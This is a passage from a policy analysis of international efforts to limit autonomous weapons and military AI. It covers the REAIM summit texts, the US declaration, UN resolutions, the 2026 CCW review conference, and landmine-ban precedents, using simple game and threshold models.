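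The timing has become less favourable since then. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes autonomous weapons as causing casualties every day in the war in Ukraine. That description probably includes drones whose pilots still choose the target, but armies now know from experience how useful partial autonomy is. A ban on large swarms that choose their own targets could still come early.

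The arguments for banning blinding lasers and autonomous weapons can both weaken as technology improves. An article in Just Security criticised the ICRC's claim that nobody could recover from laser blindness, on the grounds that treatments for blindness keep improving. Rosert and Sauer warned that better software may similarly weaken the claim that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

The laser protocol is a better precedent for the narrow bans that China, France and Germany have proposed than for the treaty that campaigners want. Major powers might accept one of these bans because they would give up as little as they did under the laser ban, but it would probably have little effect.

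### Secrecy and the timing of limits

States seldom restrict a technology before anyone has it. The usual explanation is that they cannot foresee the harm. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil considers this explanation incomplete and puts more weight on secrecy.

In Canfil's formal model, states that lead in a technology get drawn into competitions they cannot win. The leader hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, but secrecy also makes it hard for each side to judge the other's progress. While the leader believes it is well ahead, it sees a limit as a concession to its rivals. By the time it discovers that they are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. An early limit appeals only to an unusually far-sighted state that suspects its lead will be short.

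*Can they control the weather?* (Canfil, 2024) tests the argument on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on data about agreements since 1850 that restricted technologies in advance. The United States once did serious research on weather weapons. According to Canfil, it stopped because it feared that others would get them, not because they were impossible. It renounced hostile changes to the environment in 1972, and a treaty banning them followed in 1977. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 keeps nuclear weapons off most of the ocean floor. However, neither technology was central to any military, so low military value may explain these limits as well as foresight does.

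States made the same calculation about early air power, which became very valuable. In 1899 France, Germany and Italy accepted a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, and Britain refused it. By 1907 the three had made progress with aircraft and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had come to fear for its naval supremacy, supported renewal.

If Canfil is right, a state's support for limits would depend less on whether it makes autonomous weapons, as the producer view holds, than on whether it expects to stay ahead. A leading state that expected rivals to catch up soon would have a reason to want limits, and so would a state that expected to lose the race, as Pakistan probably does.

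It is probably too late for an early limit on simple autonomous drones. Governments can learn much about the hardware from captured drones, and several countries already know how to build them. The software is easier to hide, so governments may still misjudge who leads in swarms or automated targeting. Private companies also make early limits harder to set. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can design rules.

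### Checking software that can change

A government can show that it is complying with the mine ban by reporting how many mines it has, destroying them and inviting observers to watch. An inspector of autonomous weapons would have to establish which program a weapon runs, that the program cannot attack without a person's approval, and that nobody will change it later. Sauer notes that full autonomy may depend on a software switch, so even an accurate inspection could be out of date the next day.

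Scharre and Lamberth consider four approaches. Inspectors could examine the software, but after they left, a state could update its whole fleet far more easily than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring, or building the restriction into the hardware, might one day solve this problem. States could instead limit features that outsiders can see, for example by banning all small armed drones. That would be easier to check, but armies would also lose the piloted drones they now rely on.

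A third approach is to regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to other ships. This works less well for attacks, because a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Finally, states could restrict advanced chips or large computing centres. But guidance software already runs on cheap commercial chips, so these controls would suit the largest AI systems better than small drones.

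Inspections also reveal secrets. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles and asked to inspect Soviet space-launch sites too, because space rockets looked like missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets on open pads, so American satellites could tell them apart and the United States dropped the demand. Autonomous weapons that a treaty would allow look the same from the outside as those it would forbid. A rival that examined the software to tell them apart might also learn how to defeat the weapon.

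Weak verification should deter threatened states more than secure ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that a secure state values the weapon at 1, expects harm of 1 from a rival's weapons and gains 2 in other ways by joining. It benefits from joining even if its rival cheats, because 2 is greater than 1. For a threatened state, suppose the weapon's value and the expected harm are both 10, while the other gains are still 2. If verification is good and the rival complies with probability *p* = 0.9, joining is worth 2 + 9 = 11, which is more than the weapon's value of 10. If verification is poor and *p* is only 0.3, joining is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so the state stays out.

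But good verification would not be enough on its own. Warships are easy to count, yet Japan abandoned the interwar naval limits and Italy refused to renew them. Ford, a former US arms control official, observes that the last agreements bound only powers that did not particularly fear one another.

### The mine ban also lacks inspections

About 160 states belong to the mine ban even though it has no regular inspections. It does require members to report on their stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth list other agreements without formal verification, including the ban on expanding bullets and the Geneva Protocol. In their view, an agreement depends on states having some way to observe whether a rival complies.

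This is a good reply to the claim that verification is indispensable. It is less reassuring about autonomous weapons, because cheating on the mine ban is easier to notice and less useful than cheating on a limit on autonomous weapons would be. Mines that an army lays stay in the ground, where they injure people and engineers find them. A few thousand hidden mines would also seldom decide a war, whereas a secret software update might let thousands of drones keep attacking after jamming had stopped the other side's drones.

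Most members of the mine ban were not relying on a rival's promise. Poland joined although Russia stayed out, so it must have thought that mines were worth little or that other gains made up for giving them up. It left when it changed its mind about their value. The mine ban therefore shows that states will accept an unverified limit on a weapon they hardly need, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept one on a weapon they expect to need.

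### How the predictors should change

No treaty exists on which to test these expectations, which follow from the comparison above:

| Predictor | For autonomous weapons, compared with mines | For decision-support systems, compared with mines |
|---|---|---|
| Military threat | Stronger | Stronger, if the treaty limits the software itself |
| Alliance with the United States | Similar now, perhaps stronger later | Stronger |
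| Making the weapon or system | Stronger, especially for states that expect to stay ahead | Weaker, because buyers would also resist |
| Democracy | Weaker, and possibly reversed | Weaker |
| Regional example | Similar for states with little to lose, weaker for the rest | Weaker |

Whether a state faces a military threat should matter more to its decision about limits on autonomous weapons than on landmines, because autonomous weapons are more valuable militarily and it is harder to check whether a rival is keeping its promise. Pakistan's position suggests that a threatened state may still favor limits if it expects its rival to win the arms race.

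Of the factors that predicted support for the mine ban, democracy is the most likely to have the opposite effect on limits for autonomous weapons. Democracies joined the mine ban sooner, but Rosendorf found them less likely than mixed regimes to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons also leave behind no minefields that could embarrass a democratic government. The reversal is uncertain because his early data are limited. Many states in Latin America and Africa that have no such weapons to give up should still follow their neighbors in accepting limits.

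Decision-support systems are less like landmines in almost every way. They have no distinctive victims, they run on much the same software as civilian systems, and a person formally makes each decision. Scharre and Lamberth expect many military uses of AI to lie outside weapons, in areas such as maintenance or image processing, which makes it hard to say where a limit would begin. Whether a country produces these systems should predict little about whether it accepts limits, since a country that buys its targeting software may depend on it as much as the one that makes it. Alliance membership should predict more, because NATO's headquarters already share such software.

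Whether the landmine findings carry over would depend largely on what a limit on military AI required. Many armies say that a person already reviews each target their software recommends, so a rule requiring such a review would change little about how they operate. Threats and alliances might then keep as few states from joining as they did with the ban on blinding lasers.

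## Whether voluntary rules attract the states that reject treaties

Voluntary rules should be the easiest limits to accept, because a government that ignores them breaks no law. If being legally bound were the only obstacle, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would endorse voluntary rules on military AI even while resisting a strong treaty on autonomous weapons.

Supporters of voluntary rules think such rules bring in major powers and establish practices that other states come to expect. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called the US-led Political Declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus that would make military AI safer and more stable. Critics think such texts let governments look restrained while avoiding binding law. Sterling's *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) reported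 that when states endorsed the first such text that year, human rights experts and academics pointed out that it was not binding and did not mention drones that could kill without human intervention.

Both sides assume that the major powers will endorse the texts. That was partly true in 2023 and is much less true now.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a document that states could endorse.

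| Text | States endorsing | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 to just over 60, depending on the count | Russia, Israel |
| US-led Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 47 that month | China, Russia |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | China, Russia |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

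The first REAIM summit attracted the most powerful group of states. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states that endorsed the summit's text, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Israel declined to endorse it, according to Ynetnews.

REAIM's Call to Action (2023) asks very little of states. Most of its 25 paragraphs recognise a problem, welcome an initiative or invite more research. The firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". It invites states to write national frameworks for military AI without specifying what they should contain. It never mentions autonomous or nuclear weapons, and it warns that armies may fall behind if they adopt AI too slowly.

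The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the Blueprint for Action, was more specific. It named AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems as needing particular attention, and called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) put the number of supporters at 61. The United States was among them, but China was not (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). Russia could not sign because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*).

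REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), from the third summit, reads more like advice to a defence ministry. It recommends legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, testing for defined uses, training before operational use, records that let investigators trace a mistake, and a senior official responsible for military AI. It also says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Many of the recommendations are still weakly worded. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments and crisis-communication arrangements, and share information on their policies only where national security allows.

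The text no longer contained the nuclear clause. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compared the text with the advice of a commission set up to support the summits. The text included two of the commission's five core recommendations and left out three: a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

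### Why fewer states endorsed the third text

In Seoul, 61 of the 96 countries present (64 per cent) signed, based on the attendance figure in Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). In A Coruña, 35 of 85 (41 per cent) signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Later endorsements narrowed the gap. RSIS counted 40 states three weeks after the A Coruña summit, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

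Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned and lost momentum. RSIS rejects the suggestion that the UN's discussions drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those too.

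Another AI summit that month helps separate the first two reasons. In New Delhi, 86 countries endorsed a general declaration on trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, AFP (2026) reported. The United States and China both signed it about two weeks after refusing the text in A Coruña, so bad relations did not stop either from signing a joint document on AI. The text they refused had some practical content and concerned their armed forces, a much more sensitive subject than New Delhi's.

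The A Coruña text dropped the nuclear clause that was in the Seoul text, but this did not win the support of most nuclear-armed states either. Of the nine, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on the list of supporters. China rejected both texts.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves while an adversary does not. That describes a treaty banning a useful weapon well. It explains the A Coruña refusals less well, because an army that tests its software and trains its operators loses little to a rival that doesn't, and may end up with weapons that work better. In the formula used for the security view, *v* was close to zero, so even a small gain in goodwill (*b*) should have been enough. A government that still refused probably saw no gain in endorsing, or objected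 to other states having a say in how it uses AI.

### The American declaration

The United States launched its own text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, at the summit in The Hague. According to the declaration, military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security", and states should keep it within a responsible human chain of command and try to minimise bias and accidents. The ten measures in the revised version include legal reviews, training, testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

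The South China Morning Post reported in November 2023 that 45 countries, many of them American allies and partners, had joined the U.S. declaration on military AI. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* put the figure at 47 later that month. Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined, so the group was not limited to allies. But China and Russia, whose militaries most concerned Washington, did not join.

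The February version included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, in almost the same words the Seoul summit later used. The United States dropped it before inviting other states to join. Nobody had a chance to endorse the February version, so it is impossible to say whether the sentence would have kept any states away.

The declaration's current standing is uncertain. It requires no inspections or regular reports, so a government can stop following it without announcing anything. The Trump administration has since voted against a UN resolution on the same subject and did not endorse the A Coruña text. It is probably not recruiting new endorsers for a declaration written under President Biden. Other endorsers can keep applying the ten measures, but the declaration was meant to draw other states towards American practice, and it has lost much of that purpose if the United States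 no longer promotes it.

### Resolutions on military AI

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in 2025, arranged a three-day informal exchange in Geneva for June 2026, but neither resolution requires militaries to stop doing anything.

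The second resolution nevertheless lost American support. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, and the Arms Control Association reported that the United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States also reversed its position on autonomous weapons that year. Since this resolution contained even less that could restrict a weapon, the change probably reflects the administration's general dislike of international rules on AI as much as any military calculation.

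An even less demanding arrangement has attracted the five oldest nuclear powers. In the summer of 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research opened a centre on AI, peace and security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October the institute announced a forum on military AI at the centre and said it was drafting voluntary guidelines for companies. Funding the centre does not commit a government to follow its recommendations, which may be why Russia and the United States were both willing to do it.

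### Human control of nuclear weapons

Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons (RSIS 2025). This was something of a shift for China. Two months earlier it had not joined the Seoul text, which included a nuclear clause, and GZERO Media (2024) noted then that the White House had already described a Chinese refusal on the subject.

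The Lima statement covers only the decision to launch, whereas the Seoul clause also covers actions that inform that decision. If software analyzes satellite data and warns a president of incoming missiles, the president still decides whether to launch, so the arrangement is consistent with what Biden and Xi said. Whether it satisfies the Seoul clause depends on how closely officers check the warning in the few minutes they have.

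A 2025 General Assembly resolution "[d]emands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The Arms Control Association gives the First Committee's vote as 115 to 8. NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) gives 118 to 9, which is probably the later vote in the full Assembly. According to RSIS, all nine nuclear-armed states voted against or abstained. At least 35 of the 44 abstentions came from other states, many of them probably allies under a nuclear umbrella.

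The United States and China promised each other the narrow version of a rule but declined to support a wider version proposed by states without nuclear weapons. The same division appeared on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the nuclear weapons ban, meeting at a UN conference, called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control and warned about AI in early-warning systems. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

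### Who accepts which kind of rule

The A Coruña list can be compared with positions on a binding instrument for autonomous weapons. The two cover different things, since the A Coruña text concerns all military AI, but together they separate governments quite well:

| | Wants a binding instrument | Opposes one or sees no need |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the A Coruña text | Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Panama | Britain |
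| Did not endorse it | Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand | India, Israel, Russia, United States |

China belongs in the bottom row, but it is hard to assign to a column because it supports a very narrow ban. South Korea, Türkiye and Ukraine endorsed the text but have at some point refused treaty talks or abstained on the UN resolutions about autonomous weapons, so they are closer to Britain than to Austria. The United States was in the same position as Britain until 2025.

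In 2026, voluntary rules did not attract the states that reject treaties. India, Israel, Russia and the United States were all missing from the top row. The text drew more support from governments that are willing to discuss how their armies use AI but are undecided about a treaty or prefer to rely on existing law.

Voluntary texts also have fewer supporters than a treaty does, though one would expect them to have more. By September 2026, 130 states had said they wanted binding law on autonomous weapons. Only 45 states had endorsed the A Coruña text, so at least 85 treaty supporters had not. Many of them were not at the summit, and a country with no military AI has little use for advice on testing it. A few may also dislike texts that open with the benefits of military AI, as all the REAIM documents do. The comparison somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because a government can call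 for one in a single sentence of a speech and may never have to join.

American allies were much more likely than other countries to endorse the text. Of the 36 countries with a defence treaty with the United States, 28 (78 per cent) are on the Spanish list, compared with 17 of the other 156 UN members (11 per cent), excluding the United States. These 28 allies endorsed the text although Washington had refused it. Most allies also differed from Washington on the UN resolution about autonomous weapons, but an endorsement is slightly stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than a vote, because a government has to decide to add its name.

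The eight allies missing from the list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Thailand. The first four depend on American protection against Russia more than almost any other country, and may have been among the governments that hesitated because of the tension with Washington. But they also abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024, when the United States voted yes, so they may instead be wary of any text that could later restrict weapons they want for their own defence. Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text.

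### Depth against breadth

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom published the best-known argument about this trade-off in 1996. Other scholars had observed that states obey most treaties most of the time, and concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may obey because the treaties require them to do what they would have done anyway.

They defined an agreement's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would do without it. If an army would test 80 per cent of its AI systems before using them anyway, an agreement that requires it to test 75 per cent has no depth for that army, and full compliance doesn't show that the agreement changed anything. A requirement to test 100 per cent would have some depth, because the army would have to test more. The temptation to cheat grows with depth, so they argued that deep agreements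 need a credible punishment for cheating.

On this argument, a text with no punishment must be shallow, or states will ignore it. The REAIM summits fit the first half fairly well. They also suggest that even slightly deeper commitments quickly lose support, since the number of endorsers fell from 61 to 45, although the politics of early 2026 explain some of the fall.

The scholars whom Downs and his co-authors criticised, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, reasonably argued that states often break rules because the rules are unclear or the states lack the means to comply. A small army may want to test its targeting software but not know how. Guidance and training, which the A Coruña text covers in several paragraphs, could help that army comply even without any threat of punishment. The argument hardly applies to the United States or China, which have many engineers.

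It is also hard to tell whether a text has changed anyone's behaviour. Jana von Stein studied this problem in 2005 using a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons had found that countries that made the promise more reliably left payments unrestricted than countries that did not. Von Stein pointed out that the Fund encouraged countries to make the promise after they had removed their restrictions. When she allowed for this, the promise appeared to have much less effect. She described such agreements as screening states more than constraining them.

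An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Of 100 states, 60 already test their military AI thoroughly. Fifty of those 60 endorse a voluntary text recommending such testing, as do 5 of the other 40, but no state changes its practice. A researcher would still find that 50 of the 55 endorsers (91 per cent) test their systems thoroughly, compared with 10 of the 45 other states (22 per cent), and might conclude that the text caused the difference.

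Agreements may still affect behavior despite selection. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied to von Stein in the same year by comparing countries that had made the promise with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. Gleditsch and colleagues faced the same problem in their study of mine use and could not settle it either. In all these cases, the answer depends on what the members would have done without the agreement, which nobody can observe directly.

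### Whether any text has changed a weapon or a policy

The leading endorsers of voluntary rules already had their own national policies. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, a month before the United States launched the Political Declaration. Britain published its policy on military AI in 2022. The international texts that both governments then endorsed were shallow agreements, because they largely described what the two had already decided to do.

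Other governments may have written national policies because the summits invited them to, but armies buying AI systems would have needed some policy anyway. The evidence would be more convincing if a country had cancelled a weapon, added a human approval step or changed its orders to troops, and cited one of these texts as the reason. There is no well-known case of this.

The American record also shows that an endorsement does little to restrain a later government. The United States had endorsed the Call to Action, the Blueprint and its own declaration, but in 2026 it refused Anthropic's request to limit how the military could use the company's model. The refusal broke none of the three texts, because none forbids autonomous weapons.

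Voluntary limits have worked on other weapons. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have sometimes restrained themselves through non-binding or even unspoken agreements. Scharre and Lamberth judge an agreement's success by what armies do, whatever form the agreement takes. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty.

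The 1991 pledges called for substantial changes, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Only two states had to act, both had come to see the weapons as a danger to themselves, and each could watch some of what the other did. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind, and an army can't easily respond in kind to a software change it never notices. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was made under the conditions closest to those of 1991, because each side has its own reasons to keep a human in charge of a nuclear launch, whatever the other does. Those reasons also suggest that the statement probably changed little, as neither government is known to have planned to let software make that decision.

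## What happens to a treaty when major powers stay out

In 2026 Russia and the United States refused both the voluntary text in A Coruña and negotiations on a treaty, so supporters of limits on autonomous weapons may have to go ahead without them. A major power can harm a treaty by blocking negotiations, by making other states less willing to join, or by continuing to use and sell the weapon despite the treaty. Russia and the United States blocked negotiations in November 2026, which they could do only because the CCW decides by consensus. The other two harms depend on how other states react. The best evidence on those reactions comes from the bans on mines and cluster munitions, which the largest military powers have not joined.

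### Russia's fight over the agenda

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, but the dispute that disrupted it had started the week before. Two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and one on mines and booby traps, had ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that Russia would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member state complained about a speech, the whole slot would have to stop.

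These conditions would have applied to campaigners and every other observer, but Russia was mainly objecting to the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and often condemns the war in Ukraine when it speaks. Ireland, speaking for the EU, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty.

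The dispute over observers then disrupted the opening day of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Many international bodies settle such disputes by majority vote, but the CCW does not, so a state can veto the agenda and use up a five-day conference without having to argue against a treaty.

Russia may not have started the fight to stop a treaty, since it had made the same demand at the two protocol meetings, where no treaty on autonomous weapons was at stake. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes a similar dispute two years earlier, which forced the CCW's annual meeting to proceed informally. Russia's quarrel with the EU was probably genuine, but the delay also helped Russia resist a treaty.

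### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold followed how the wording changed in the closed meetings, relying partly on what delegates said in the corridors:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
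| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 text, and both were gone by 3:30. The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. A delegation without instructions can't trade concessions, so the majority kept conceding and got little in return.

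The United States wanted voluntary norms instead of a treaty, according to Jurist. It had also opposed binding rules in September, when *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that the expert group would agree on anything. The group ended that session with a much weakened report. Russia made the last objections in November, so nobody knows whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text on its own.

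The mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It neither mentions nor excludes prohibitions. The CCW could therefore, in principle, adopt a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028, but either Russia or the United States could stop the group from agreeing on a text, or later stop the member states from making it binding.

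Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Associated Press it was a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for more. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on binding rules. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

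The two years could still be useful if supporters later take the draft to another forum, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. But that treaty's text was finished, and only three states objected to it. A draft on autonomous weapons written to satisfy Russia and the United States may be too weak to be worth moving. Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, has urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process modelled on the mine and cluster munition bans. This would remove Russia's veto, but other states would still have to decide whether to join a treaty without Russia.

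### When one refusal leads to others

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied choices that depend on how many other people make the same choice. In a 1973 essay, he discussed ice hockey players who went without helmets even though many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one. A player who wore a helmet alone would give up an advantage. Governments deciding whether to join a weapons treaty are in a similar position.

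In a simple model of this kind, a state joins if *g* × *n* is at least *c* + *r*. Here *n* is the number of other members, and *g* is how much each adds to the value of joining, through shared benefits and peer pressure. The weapon's value to the state, whether or not a rival joins, is *c*, and *r* is the extra disadvantage of restraint while a rival stays outside.

In a hypothetical group of ten states, A to J, *g* is 1 and J is a major power that will not join regardless of what the others do. For the other nine, *c* rises in steps of 1, from 0 for A to 8 for I. If none of them fears J, *r* is 0 for all of them. A joins at once because it loses nothing by joining. B needs one other member, so it joins after A. C needs two, so it joins after B, and so on until all nine have joined despite J's refusal.

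If one state does fear J, it needs four more members before it will join. If that state is I, it needs 12 other members, more than there are, so it stays out, but the other eight still join. If it is B, the treaty collapses. B now needs five other members and finds only A. C needs two and also finds only A, so it stays out, and so do D through I, even though none of these seven states fears J.

Treaties hold up much better when many states have nothing to give up. Suppose A to E will join without any other members (*c* = 0), while F, G, H and I normally need 3, 4, 5 and 6 other members. F fears J, so it needs seven instead of three. A to E join immediately, and G, H and I follow. That gives F eight other members, more than the seven it needs, so it joins too.

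| Value of the weapon (*c*) for states A to I | State that fears J | States that join |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | None | All nine |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | I | Eight |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | B | Only A |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 6 | F | All nine |

The even steps follow a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He imagined a hundred people, each ready to riot once a certain number of others had started, and showed that changing one person's threshold could reduce a riot of a hundred to one person breaking windows.

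The model also covers states leaving a treaty. Suppose all nine states have joined and J then threatens D, adding 10 to what D gives up by staying in. With the even steps, D leaves and I, H, G, F and E follow one after another, until only A, B and C remain. If instead five states have nothing to give up and J threatens F, only F leaves.

The mine ban has mostly held without the major powers. Most of the states that signed it in 1997 had little use for mines, so they did not wait for the major powers to join. Five of Russia's neighbours have since left, but about 160 states remain. The major powers' refusal seems to have kept out mainly some of their rivals, such as Pakistan, which has stayed out alongside India. It is too early to rule out that the five exits will prompt others, because parliaments take time to act and the last of the five left only in February 2026.

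The model assumes that every new member makes joining more attractive, which may be wrong. A state outside the ban becomes safer when its neighbours destroy their mines, and it keeps its own, so it may have less reason to join. Karlas and Mathy both find that states tend to follow their regions, which suggests that neighbours' example usually outweighs this incentive to stay out. The model also counts all members equally, but the United States would bring more money for mine clearance than most members, and other states might value its membership more.

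### Bower's case that the mine ban changed outsiders

A treaty may also influence states that never join it. The political scientist Adam Bower has made the fullest case for this in his work on the mine ban. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of his book *Norms Without the Great Powers*, he argues that several non-members have partly adopted the ban and support an eventual complete prohibition.

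The United States is his main example. In 2021 he and a co-author set out the evidence in Just Security's *Undermining Norms*:

- **Use.** American forces had not used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one minor case in Afghanistan in 2002.
- **Production.** The United States had bought no new ones for more than two decades. It had spent over $2 billion on alternatives, and the batteries in its remaining mines could not be replaced, so the stock was slowly expiring.
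- **Trade.** It had not sold or given anti-personnel mines to anyone since 1992.

In *Entrapping Gulliver*, an article on American mine policy, Bower argues that campaigners and sympathetic politicians at home exploited the gap between what American officials said and what they did. Officials who had agreed that mines harmed civilians then had to explain why American mines were different, and each administration tried to reduce the criticism by making some concessions.

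An episode in 2021 fits this account well. In April a Pentagon official indicated that President Biden would keep Donald Trump's looser policy on mines. After a swift backlash, the American ambassador to the UN announced a formal review, and Biden tightened the policy the following year. Trump's officials also seem to have expected criticism. They finished their own review in 2018 without telling the public it was under way, and announced the result only in 2020.

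The timing is a problem for Bower's argument, however. The United States last used mines on a large scale in 1991 and stopped exporting them in 1992, years before the 1997 treaty. The treaty cannot have started this restraint, though it may have helped sustain it. American forces also had little need for minefields in the wars they fought after 1991, because few of their enemies could attack them with large ground forces. Either stigma or low military value would have produced the same thirty years of restraint.

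### American mine policy since 1994

American policy has changed repeatedly since President Clinton asked the UN to work for the "eventual elimination" of these mines:

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Clinton | Called for eventual elimination, but later refused to join the treaty |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Rejected a ban, but began phasing out mines that stay active indefinitely |
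| 2014 | Obama | Ended production and acquisition, and allowed use only in Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allowed self-destructing mines anywhere, on a regional commander's authority |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored most of the 2014 policy |
| 2024 | Biden | Sent mines to Ukraine as an exception |
| 2025 | Trump | Again removed the geographic limits and let commanders decide |

For most of this period, practice changed far less than policy. Bower and his co-author found that the 2020 decision had little practical effect in its first year or so. The Pentagon bought no mines, and there was no sign that it had used any. Still, CNA, an American research organisation, observed in *The work of the Mine Ban Treaty is unfinished* (2024) that Trump had been able to set back decades of progress "with the stroke of a pen".

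Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the 2025 change in a memo issued on 2 December (Department of War, 2025). He called mines a "force multiplier" that helps a smaller force hold off a larger enemy. He set interim rules and ordered officials to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days. Under the interim rules, the services may destroy only mines that are unsafe or don't work, whereas Obama had planned to destroy all stocks not needed for Korea.

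Parts of the memo still support Bower. American forces may use only mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that disables them if self-destruction fails. Commanders may authorise them only in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". The 2020 policy used the same phrase, which Bower took as a sign that mines were no longer an ordinary weapon. But the memo cites the CCW's 1996 mines protocol, which the United States has joined, as the source of American legal duties, and never mentions the Ottawa Convention. This suggests that the protocol, though weaker, now has more influence on American mine policy than the convention the United States refused to join.

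### Mines and cluster munitions for Ukraine

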